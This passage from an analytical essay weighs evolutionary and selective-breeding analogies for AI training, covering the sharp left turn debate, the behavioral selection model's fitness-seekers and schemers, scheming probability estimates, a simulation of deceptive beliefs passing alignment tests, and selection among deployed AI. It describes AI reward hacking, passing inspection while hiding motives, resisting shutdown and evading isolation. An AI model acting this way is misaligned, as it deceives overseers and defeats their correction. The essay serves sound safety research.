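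The point about the word "alien" is a good one, but a motive can be human and still not be the one developers wanted. Grok's developer presumably didn't want it to take on the character of Hitler. In the insecure-code experiments, the models also took on a character that nobody had intended, which raises a similar problem for the example of the child.

Barnett and colleagues' other main objection is that the theory can't be tested. Friendly behavior doesn't count against it, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that training would produce friendly behavior whatever a model's real goals were. By that reasoning, a kind colleague might be planning to harm everyone in the office. Soares had partly conceded the problem in 2022. He wrote that people who doubted his view were likely to keep doubting it until too late, because most of the evidence he expected before then had already appeared. He found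 this inconvenient, and said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. But his admission means that the theory has to rely on the human case more heavily than a single example would normally justify.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, replied to MacAskill that the book doesn't rest on the analogy alone. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, together with examples from AI, to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. From this they conclude only that alignment is not trivial. They then add that

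- some of the complications are hard to notice;
- some are hard to fix;
- some appear only after an AI has thought and learned for a long time, reflected on its own goals, or built other AI systems.

They need these additions to conclude that alignment is unrealistically difficult at present. Gillen also argues that MacAskill's list conflates a single training run, which is what evolution is comparable to, with the wider development process, in which developers can pause to inspect a model and change its training.

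Another reader doubted that the book is so precise. The reader thought few people would take it to be about single training runs, and said it never carefully discusses what happens when developers look at their results and adjust. Gillen also couldn't remember such a discussion, but didn't think a book for a general audience needed one.

Gillen's version is easier to defend, partly because it assumes less about evolution. It needs only a process that selects on behavior, a mind whose drives differ from what the process favored, and new situations in which the difference matters. None of the objections from Sotala, Cannell and MacAskill undermines these conditions. Together, these conditions support the modest conclusion, though the key-collecting agent supports it more directly.

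The strong conclusion depends on Gillen's additional premises, for which evolution can provide little evidence. Nobody was watching for unwanted drives in early humans or trying to correct them, so human history can't show how hard such drives are to detect and correct. Researchers can study this in experiments on models, where attempts to contain emergent misalignment and to preserve a trained character have so far had mixed results.

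## The argument that capabilities will outrun training

Humans who lived 100,000 years ago had much the same bodies and intelligence as people today. In the roughly 5,000 generations since, their descendants have learned to farm, cure diseases and fly to the Moon, while the human genome has barely changed. Some AI safety researchers see this history as a second warning, alongside the one about genetic fitness, that an AI might likewise gain abilities through its own learning faster than training can correct its goals.

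In 2022, Soares called such an event a "sharp left turn." The term applies only when an AI's abilities suddenly become much broader and, at the same time, the good behavior it learned in training breaks down.

### Soares's premises

Soares, in *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, reasons roughly like this:

1. At some point an AI will be able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world.
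2. Many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and these lessons also work in new fields.
3. Nothing pulls an AI's goals toward what its developers want with similar force, because accurate thinking can serve almost any goal.
4. Better thinking also weakens the restraints that developers trained into the AI. For example, it can work out that it will achieve less if someone shuts it down.
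5. Therefore, when the AI's abilities leap ahead, its good behavior will by default fail.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape and to answer moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities become general, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown. It doesn't need to redesign itself to gain general abilities, since humans overtook every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

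Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, has argued that goals should generalize further than abilities, because it is easier to know what people want than to achieve it. For example, someone can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise if an AI already wants to do what people want, but Soares worries that the AI may only seem to want that.

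The first premise relies more on human history. Humans reached the Moon without being bred for rocket engineering. Critics attributed this jump in human capabilities to culture and thought that nothing already inside human culture could repeat it. Soares knew of this objection but chose not to argue the point.

### Pope's reply

A year later, the AI researcher Quintin Pope developed this objection into a detailed reply, *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He starts with how other animals learn. Each animal learns throughout its life, but its learning disappears when it dies. The next generation inherits only genes, slightly changed by selection. Evolution had therefore produced brains that learned an enormous amount, almost all of which was lost.

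Humans got around this by teaching each other, so each generation could build on part of what the last one had learned. Pope argues that brains had been improving smoothly, and that abilities jumped because learning began to accumulate.

Pope estimates how much learning had been going to waste. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, then one brain makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

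updates in the time that natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of this, about 126,000 updates' worth survives. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats one brain update, which might record where someone left their shoes, as equal to one generation of selection across a whole population. The fraction of learning that culture preserves is also a guess, though Pope intends it to be cautious. If the true fraction were one in a billion, culture would be only about as fast as evolution. Pope later wrote that culture released about a billion times more optimization, which would require it to preserve nearly everything people learn. On the more cautious assumption, the factor is 100,000. But Pope's argument requires only that the factor be very large, which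 is plausible given the speed of human history.

AI developers waste much less computation because they put most of it into one large training run and keep the resulting weights, instead of training millions of small models and deleting them. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, reusing all the earlier computation would add only about 11 percent. Pope also mentions a method that trains one learning process inside another and spends 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner one as on the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

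Pope concludes that AI has no comparable stock of unused learning, so the human jump is no evidence that AI will make one.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says he thinks this goes too far. He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously aimed at genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring, so the actual history should worry us at least a little. Pope answers that waste on this scale made a jump in human capabilities almost certain, whether or not intelligence has any general tendency to jump.

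Both points can be right. Suppose the jump was certain if a general tendency exists and 99 percent likely if it doesn't. Seeing the jump then multiplies the odds of the tendency by only about 1.01 (1/0.99), while seeing no jump would have ruled it out. The disagreement is about how confident we should be in Pope's explanation of the human case.

That explanation may be incomplete. One reader pointed out that humans made another leap when they took up farming, long after they had begun to pass on knowledge. Culture could explain this leap too, since larger and more settled populations can produce and preserve more ideas. If so, the human jump was more than a one-time gain from learning that had previously been wasted. Progress could accelerate again whenever learners became more numerous or shared knowledge better, and AI systems can do both.

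Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, finds a different gap in Pope's reply. Byrnes divides cultural progress into three parts: people produce and pass on ideas, they select the good ones, and they keep building on those. Pope mainly discusses the first. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new information, because they can tell which ideas make sense and remember what they worked out. Byrnes thought that the models available in early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, because catching a mistake during a task did not permanently change the model. If later systems acquire all three abilities, their progress could speed up for a reason Pope doesn't address.

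### Learning within a long context

Capabilities could begin to outrun training with an agent that learns mostly as it works, like the one in Steinhardt's 2022 thought experiment. Like evolution, gradient descent would then have produced a learner whose later learning it doesn't directly control.

Models can already learn in this way to some extent. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model picks up new patterns from examples in its prompt, including patterns absent from its training data. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* concludes that this counts as learning, and that it is effective but limited on unfamiliar tasks. The model infers patterns from regularities in the prompt, so its accuracy can vary widely between tasks that are formally similar. This would seriously limit an agent that had to master new sciences within its context.

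A single context also contains very little compared with the training data. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read ten million times as much as fits in a million-token context. In evolution the ratio was reversed, as each brain made a billion updates for every round of selection.

If a billion people each exchanged 10,000 tokens with a model, their conversations together would be as long as its training data. What the model learns in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends unless someone saves it, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. So some of what AI learns does go unused, but most of it probably repeats what the model already knew, and developers can train the next model on the useful parts.

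Long reasoning during reinforcement learning is a closer match, because the model may work through a lot of text before each change to its weights. But training can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, whereas evolution could not write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next, while a newborn animal has to start again.

Learning within a context therefore resembles the waste in Pope's account more than the escape from it. But Steinhardt's concern doesn't depend on an escape. An agent that works for a month could learn enough to change its plans before anyone updates its weights, even if it forgot everything afterward. As Pope points out, developers can step in at any time, unlike evolution, but checking becomes difficult when thousands of agents work faster than people can read.

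### Lasting memory and shared notes

An agent can keep what it learned by taking notes. In a discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one participant suggests that a model could leave itself a reminder of where to look first for a certain kind of bug. Another replies that this isn't real continual learning, because a language model's understanding has to be in its weights.

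People also accumulated knowledge through notes and books, which hold only a small part of what their writers knew. Pope's own estimate assumes that culture loses 9,999 parts in 10,000, yet it still implies an enormous acceleration. So leaving most things out doesn't disqualify notes as a form of culture.

The greater difficulty is that a model with fixed weights can keep adding notes indefinitely while its ability to understand them stays about the same. Studying a textbook for a year changes a student's brain, so the student can go on to a harder book. The model has to put its notes back into its context each time, and it can use only as many as fit.

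*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes a related distinction between learning from the products of cultural transmission, such as books, as current AI systems do, and taking part in the process, which they don't. The paper concedes that it is hard to show that general intelligence requires taking part. Sharing notes would at least be a start, and agents do share them. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a message board in 2026.

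Shared notes come closer than a long context to the loop that Pope considers missing, because what one agent learns can remain after it stops running and help other agents. The agents still have to select good notes over bad ones, or errors will accumulate along with useful lessons. Developers complete the loop when they train a new model on the notes, since that model can absorb what earlier ones learned and write better notes. People still decide when this happens, and they can read the notes first.

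### AI systems that do AI research

Pope accepted that AI could progress very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered new data to train themselves on. But Pope thought neither would release a huge stock of wasted learning, so progress should be less abrupt than the human jump and leave more time for experiments.

Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that improve training or create training data are close parallels to human culture. Improving training resembles working out how to teach, and creating training data resembles writing books for one's children. The AI version is more powerful in one respect, because humans could improve their teaching but not the design of their brains. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so a loop in which AI improves AI has already begun to form, though people still run it.

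Pope's comparison may also leave out the gains available from better learning methods. Brains learn from far less data than neural networks do, so much better methods are possible. One reader of Pope's essay imagines an AI that learns as efficiently as a person but has a much larger memory. At one token per second, 10 trillion tokens would give it about 317,000 years of experience. The reader agrees that this would cause an extremely abrupt jump in capabilities, but doesn't expect developers to switch to such efficient learning all at once. Automated research makes it more likely that better methods will be discovered soon, though they could still arrive as a series of smaller improvements.

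How far the loop can go without people depends on whether AI systems can recognize good results. In a simple version that Pope describes, a model produces many answers, a judge picks the best, and developers train the next model on those. This can continue until the judge's scores stop tracking real quality, as they eventually do in most fields. Chess and formal proofs are exceptions, because a computer can check who won or whether a proof is valid. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer checked.

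Research on AI capabilities also has some fairly reliable checks, such as whether a new method lowers prediction error, but no comparable test can show that a model has the right goals. Automated research should improve most quickly whatever it can measure, which gives Soares's second and third premises some support that doesn't depend on evolution.

Pope expects methods for shaping a model's behavior to survive such progress. The essay lists eight of these methods and eleven recent technical advances, and Pope predicts no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs of method and advance. Training on human feedback, for example, should still work after developers change how they balance model size against data. But most of the eleven advances improve efficiency, such as by allowing training on cheaper hardware. They are little evidence of how the methods would work on a system that learns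 in a new way or comes up with options its developers never considered.

Byrnes uses a story to show how much such options could matter. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who gives humans carefully chosen drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and leaves. When she returns today, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and playing video games to satisfy their urge to explore. Her design worked in the tests, but people used their abilities to create a world she had never tested it in. Byrnes accepts that AI developers, unlike Ev, can stay and supervise.

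Experiments since Pope's essay have found more conflict than it predicted, including o3's growing sensitivity to its grader and sabotage by a model that had learned to cheat. These changes were not sharp left turns, because they developed over the course of training and researchers caught them by comparing versions or running tests. But catching them took time, and people may have less time between models as AI systems do more of the research.

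## Selective breeding and the motives that training selects

Developers who keep supervising and correcting an AI are more like animal breeders than like natural selection. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this comparison in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to let others correct them) would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behavior people show today. He adds that if the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding program, it might not fail until abilities were far beyond today's.

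Nobody has bred humans this way, and Christiano's conclusion is tentative. But people have bred many other animals, sometimes for behavior and sometimes for yield, with very different results.

### Breeding for tameness

Dogs are the most encouraging case. *Selective Breeding as a Better Analogy for Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that breeders choose an animal's surroundings as well as its mates, much as developers choose training data and rewards. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face strongly raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds selected for aggression.

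An experiment with foxes suggests that selective breeding can change an animal's motives quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, choosing the ones that reacted most calmly to people. Within a few decades, many of their descendants sought human contact much as dogs do. However, the farm foxes he started with were already bred in captivity, so they were not fully wild.

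Dogs and tame foxes spend their lives around people, so breeders can observe most of the behavior that matters. The 2026 essay describes a hypothetical case in which dogs become superintelligent. The dogs might then replace humans with ideal owners who love them and play with them more than any human would. Breeders have never tested whether dogs would do this, because no dog has ever been able to.

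Gradient descent should control behavior more precisely than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear. A language model can also represent what people want from a companion, which a dog's genome can't. The essay concludes that carefully trained models might turn out better than dogs, though it notes that narrow training can change a model's whole character, as in the insecure-code experiments.

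One critic of the breeding comparison uses tigers to show what selection can miss. A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to people, but its prey can barely distinguish orange from green. Selection acted on how tigers look to deer, not on how they look to people. Developers may have similar blind spots. Dog breeders who wanted flat faces produced pugs that struggle to breathe, and developers know much less about the systems they start with than breeders know about dogs.

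Networks tend to learn simple rules, which is a good reason to think their behavior outside the tests won't be arbitrary. But the simplest rule that fits the training data may still not be the one developers wanted, as with the agent that learned to follow its partner.

### Hens bred for eggs

Farm animals provide a better test of what happens to unmeasured behavior, because researchers have recorded the damage. Laying hens often share a cage, and some peck their cage mates to death. Egg producers usually limit this by trimming beaks and dimming the lights. *Methods to Address Poultry Robustness and Welfare Issues through Breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes experiments in which researchers did neither, so that the full effect of the hens' behavior would show.

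Muir took hens from a commercial line, put each family in its own cages, and bred from the families that did best as a group. In five generations, annual deaths fell from 68 to 8.8 percent, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Some of the extra eggs came from better survival, since the average includes hens that died early.

Meanwhile, the company that owned the line kept breeding it for productivity in single-bird cages. After 20 years, the researchers compared the company's hens with the group-selected hens and an unselected line from the original stock.

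| How the line was bred | Eggs when housed alone | Deaths in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|
| For individual yield | Most | 89% |
| For the yield of the group | Intermediate | 20% |
| Unselected | Fewest | 54% |

When hens with untrimmed beaks shared 12-bird cages in full light, the group-selected hens laid the most eggs, outperforming the hens that were best by the company's own measure. The breeders hadn't selected for aggression, but a hen living alone can't attack other hens, so aggression didn't lower its score and could increase as a trait correlated with productivity. The breeders successfully selected for what they measured, and the harm appeared when the hens were put in conditions the measurements hadn't covered.

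Even when breeders test animals together, selecting the best individuals can make the whole group worse if the genes that help an animal also harm its neighbors. Muir and colleagues kept quail in cages of 16 and bred them for weight at 43 days. Quail housed with random companions showed no clear improvement. Quail housed with relatives improved about ten times as much, and 6.6 percent of them died, compared with 8.5 percent in the random groups. A quail that attacks its relatives lowers the scores of birds that share many of its genes, so selection works against the attacks.

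Other species show the same pattern. According to *The Prospects of Selection for Social Genetic Effects* (2014), selecting whole groups changed the leaf area of a small plant and the population size of flour beetles, while selecting individuals changed neither.

Natural selection between groups is probably too weak to produce much cooperation. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* explains that group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange members, and die out completely when they fail. Most biologists think these conditions are rare in nature, but a breeder can easily create them, which supports Christiano's claim that deliberate selection can achieve things natural selection doesn't. Developers could likewise reward a team of AI agents for its joint results. But group selection favors whatever raises the group's score. Hens lay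 more eggs when they don't fight, while a team of agents might score higher by hiding one another's mistakes.

### Programs that exploited the measure

Breeders work with animals whose bodies limit what they can do. Digital evolution removes many of these limits. Researchers copy computer programs with random changes, score them, and make more copies of those that score well. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) compare this to breeding racehorses and collect 32 stories of surprising results. They judge that the most common surprise is that researchers selected for something other than what they intended.

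In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking. In a later project, researchers evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program and checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. The winning repair made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another experiment compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, which gave every program in the population a perfect score.

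Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. Whenever one mutated, he tested it separately and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because Ofria always used the same inputs in the test and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they encountered those inputs. When he randomized the inputs, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their reproduction. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the organisms' normal environment and removing any that reproduced faster than their ancestors.

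Selection alone made these organisms behave one way in the test and another way outside it, even though they didn't know anyone was testing them. The stories show that a breeder's control depends on the test, and that fixing an obvious flaw in the test may just favor a less obvious way around it. They can't show how common such behavior is, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising.

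### Three motives behind the same code

Unlike Ofria's organisms, language models can represent their own training and make plans about it. *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) examines which motives training would then favor. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behavior that causes training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favors actions the model expects to bring about a certain outcome.

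They draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a grading model. In simplified form, the graph is:

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes

To predict whether training favors a motive, we ask whether pursuing the motive's goal increases its influence during deployment, the period when people use the model for real work. The answer can depend on what the model can do. Suppose the motive is to get a high number in the log that records the model's rewards. If the model can raise the number only by writing better code, training will favor this motive. But if the model can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, the edit won't increase the motive's influence.

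Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something close to it such as reward.
- Schemers have a later goal, such as long-term power, and want to be selected because it helps them reach that goal.
- Mixtures of proxies aim at several earlier things, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, which together earn the highest reward.

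A coding task might have ten tests, one of which mistakenly expects a wrong answer. Each test is worth one point, and the grader gives up to five more for readable code. Correct code passes nine tests and earns at most 14 points. Code with a special exception for the faulty test can earn 15 if the grader still gives it full marks for readability. All three kinds of motive lead the agent to add the exception, so developers who look only at its code and score can't tell which motive it has. The motives lead to different behavior when the agent gets new options.

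| Motive | Reason for adding the exception | If offered a high reward for obvious misbehavior | If given unmonitored access to the company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (a fitness-seeker) | It earns more reward | Accepts | Interferes with the scoring if this raises its reward |
| Long-term power (a schemer) | It helps the agent get deployed | Refuses, to avoid exposure | Tries to gain lasting power if it expects to succeed |
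| A mixture of proxies | The agent has learned to make failing tests pass | Depends on the proxies | Depends on the proxies, and may just continue with its task |

An agent with the motive its developers intended would write correct code and report the faulty test, so it would earn less reward than the others. Developers can correct the test or change the instructions to match the reward, for example by telling the agent to pass every test, even one that looks wrong. An agent that obeys its instructions then earns full reward. In a similar intervention, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models that cheating was allowed, which greatly reduced the models' misbehavior in other situations.

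### Selecting models that pass inspection

Companies also inspect a model after training and may change it or decide not to release it. Like Ofria's test, this inspection adds a round of selection. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model motivated only by reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who regularly punish models for accepting will make such offers harder to believe.

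Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes influence-seekers, a kind of fitness-seeker whose goal is influence in deployment and which will give up reward to get it. They would try to pass inspection, as schemers would. If developers keep removing models that visibly want reward, they may end up with models whose bad motives are harder to see. Competition makes this more likely, because a company whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models can deploy one anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals.

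Other fitness-seekers might be safer than those that want reward for a whole task. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens each action according to its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action in a task has the same return. An agent that cares only about the return on its current action would then behave just like one that cares about the whole task. But nobody could take over the world in a single action, and an agent this selfish would have less reason to cooperate with its own later actions. Redwood Research doesn't rely on this much, since an agent that controlled its rewards could cheaply reward every action that had helped.

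### What very long selection would favor

Humans are mostly mixtures of proxies, with drives such as hunger and affection, but perhaps selection hasn't had enough time to produce anything else. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines that human technology stays at its present level while natural selection continues for a vastly longer time. Three sorts of people might come to dominate:

- people who value spreading their genes for its own sake;
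- people who value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible;
- people with other long-term goals who spread their genes to give those goals more power in the future.

These people correspond loosely to fitness-seekers, models with very good proxies, and schemers. Carlsmith finds it plausible that groups with long-term ideologies would win, and notes that some of the groups that come closest to maximizing reproduction today seem to have such ideologies. But he makes no firm prediction and says the comparison has many confounders. For example, natural selection acts on genomes, which build brains that then learn values. Culture also spreads some ideas at the expense of others. Humans also have no clear counterpart to an AI's chance of later escaping its developers.

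In a closer comparison, selection would act directly on whole brains that already understood genetic fitness, and would have done so from the beginning. Human values might then have been quite different by the time people discovered evolution.

For AI, Carlsmith asks which high-scoring goal training could reach most easily from the goal a model already has. So many goals could lead to scheming that one of them may be close to the model's current goal. In the same way, if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. But the Chinese restaurants might all be in one distant neighborhood. Goals that lead to scheming may likewise all require a model to start caring about what happens long after its current task, which could be a large change.

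Carlsmith gives two more reasons to doubt that schemers are closest. Earlier training has already pushed the model toward something like the intended goal, so a small correction to that goal might be enough. Gradient descent also makes small changes that each improve the score, but a model may have to change a lot before scheming brings any benefit. His personal judgment was that scheming had a probability of about 25 percent for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, trained by the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long, real-world tasks. The human thought experiment is little evidence for or against that estimate.

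### A simulation of alignment tests

The behavioral selection model doesn't specify how good a test has to be. Eicher (2026) explored this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using populations of simulated models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. A deceptive belief scores above zero on the test but has a negative true value. Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

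In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centered on zero, with a correlation of ρ. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

With no correlation, 25 percent of beliefs are deceptive, and this share rose to an average of about 35 percent under selection. With a perfect correlation, no beliefs are deceptive. A correlation of 0.8 still makes about 10 percent of all beliefs deceptive. Since only half of all beliefs score above zero, about one in five of those that look good is harmful. At this correlation, the deceptive beliefs that became permanent still varied between runs. No new beliefs appeared in this version, so the result depended heavily on chance and on which beliefs the first models held.

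Eicher then drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, about 32 percent of the beliefs in the final population counted as deceptive. The rise from 10 to 32 percent overstates the effect of selection, because the final figure includes every harmful belief that scored well, even those from the neutral cluster.

Improving the test's correlation with true value over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. When Eicher only changed the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, the models' true value fell. The best results came from doing both and also letting new beliefs enter by mutation, which reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised true value, and left test scores about the same.

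The simulation contains no language models, and its beliefs act independently and have fixed values. We can't use it to estimate how common deceptive motives are, because Eicher chose their starting share. Its most useful lesson is that selecting harder on a test doesn't make up for the test's flaws. In the simplest version, much stricter selection mainly changed how quickly the population settled and had little effect on how many deceptive beliefs it ended up with.

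### What selection cannot decide

When two motives lead to the same behavior, selection on behavior can't favor either. A simple calculation shows what it can do. If a motive has a share p of the influence in a model and a fitness of w, its share after one round of selection is

p′ = pw/w̄,

where w̄ is the average fitness. Suppose the intended motive starts with 80 percent of the influence, and fitness-seeking, scheming and a mixture of proxies share the other 20 percent. If the intended motive does 1 percent worse than the others in each round, its share falls to about 59 percent after 100 rounds and 3 percent after 500. The other three keep exactly the same proportions to one another throughout, so something other than selection has to determine which of them ends up with the most influence.

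Mallen and Shlegeris call these other influences implicit priors, and several conflict. Many long-term goals lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely. But a schemer has to work out that good scores serve its later goal, and training might favor a fitness-seeker that skips this step. Specialized habits are faster still, though they help less with unfamiliar tasks. A schemer that always pursues reward during training might also lose its original goal and become a reward-seeker.

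Pretraining may matter most for current models, which often finish reinforcement learning without ever trying forms of cheating that would have been rewarded. *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* adds that human concepts such as honesty are more likely to shape a model's motives because the model learns them this early. Selective breeding differs because the animals don't start out understanding what the breeder wants.

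This advantage could shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. o3's growing sensitivity to its grader is what we would expect if training gradually replaced its starting tendencies with something closer to fitness-seeking. OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 also seemed focused mainly on how their evaluation was scored. But a mixture of proxies that included pleasing the grader could produce the same behavior, so we can't tell from either case which motive the models had.

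The calculation also makes training look more orderly than it is. Gradient descent doesn't select from a population of finished motives, and what a model learns early affects what it tries later. If training penalizes a crude form of cheating at the start, the model may never discover a subtler form that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their account would predict little if such accidents usually decide the outcome. The account also largely leaves out how an AI's motives could change after training, either because it reflects on its own goals or because it picks up ideas from a memory that many copies share.

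## Selection among deployed AI systems

Selection continues to act on AI systems after training. Companies run more copies of the models that customers pay for, base new versions on successful ones and retire the rest. Some researchers think this means AI systems are literally evolving, or soon will be. If they are right, forecasters can apply the theory of natural selection to AI systems directly, without first showing that training resembles evolution.

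### The case that selection favors selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. "Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense because he gets to mate sooner and leaves more cubs of his own, even though he isn't malicious.

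AI systems easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary because users adapt them to different jobs. New versions resemble old ones because developers copy and adjust earlier systems or reuse their data and designs. Some versions spread more than others. Web browsers evolved similarly. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft built the replacement on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

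Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents different rules. One tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it can when doing so would help. It should therefore perform slightly better over time, and more companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off. An AI that only seems useful can also spread if users can't tell that it isn't. A careful developer can't prevent any of this alone, because less careful rivals can still build agents that outcompete its own.

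Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons for cooperation would protect people from AI systems. Animals may return favors, but humans might have nothing to offer a far more capable AI, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but AI-only groups might do better than groups that include humans. A very intelligent AI might discover moral truths by reasoning, but this would protect people only if those truths were good for humans and the AI acted on them.

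Hendrycks argues that competition already reduces safety, citing the shift from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks, which are much harder to understand. The shift shows developers giving up transparency for performance. But neural networks spread because they worked better, so their success doesn't show that selfish systems outcompete unselfish ones.

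### Who controls reproduction

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimum conditions for natural selection but deny that they must therefore become selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, but people have often killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed them, so selection has made many breeds docile. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition that covers dog breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

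Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been fully domesticated. For example, people at OpenAI decided what to build and release after GPT-4. GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among slightly changed copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

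Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Unwanted traits can also appear by accident. The hens bred for individual egg yield, for example, killed their cage mates. Control over reproduction rules out blind selection, but breeders also need to measure the right things.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with this motive must already be selfish, so the pretense can't explain where the selfishness came from. Ofria's digital organisms are a partial counterexample, since they evolved to behave differently in his test without having any motives. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that deception could build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's experience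 supports this, since he noticed the problem and eventually fixed it.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not make such control ineffective, since aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite competition. In aviation, security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but they don't think either difference would make selection favor selfishness.

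These examples show that competition can favor safety when customers or regulators recognize and demand it. Airline passengers have reason to demand it because a crash could kill them. Hendrycks worries about cases in which a company may profit from an agent that quietly breaks the law while other people bear the harm.

The two sides agree about what would happen if people lost control of AI systems. If the systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, Boudry and Friederich expect selection to favor selfishness and dominance. They call this "going feral". But they add that very capable systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection wouldn't be blind even then.

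### Breeders, ecosystems and mergers

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 PNAS article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, builds its analysis around a similar distinction, between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. It calls an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios the criteria come from the environment in which the systems operate.

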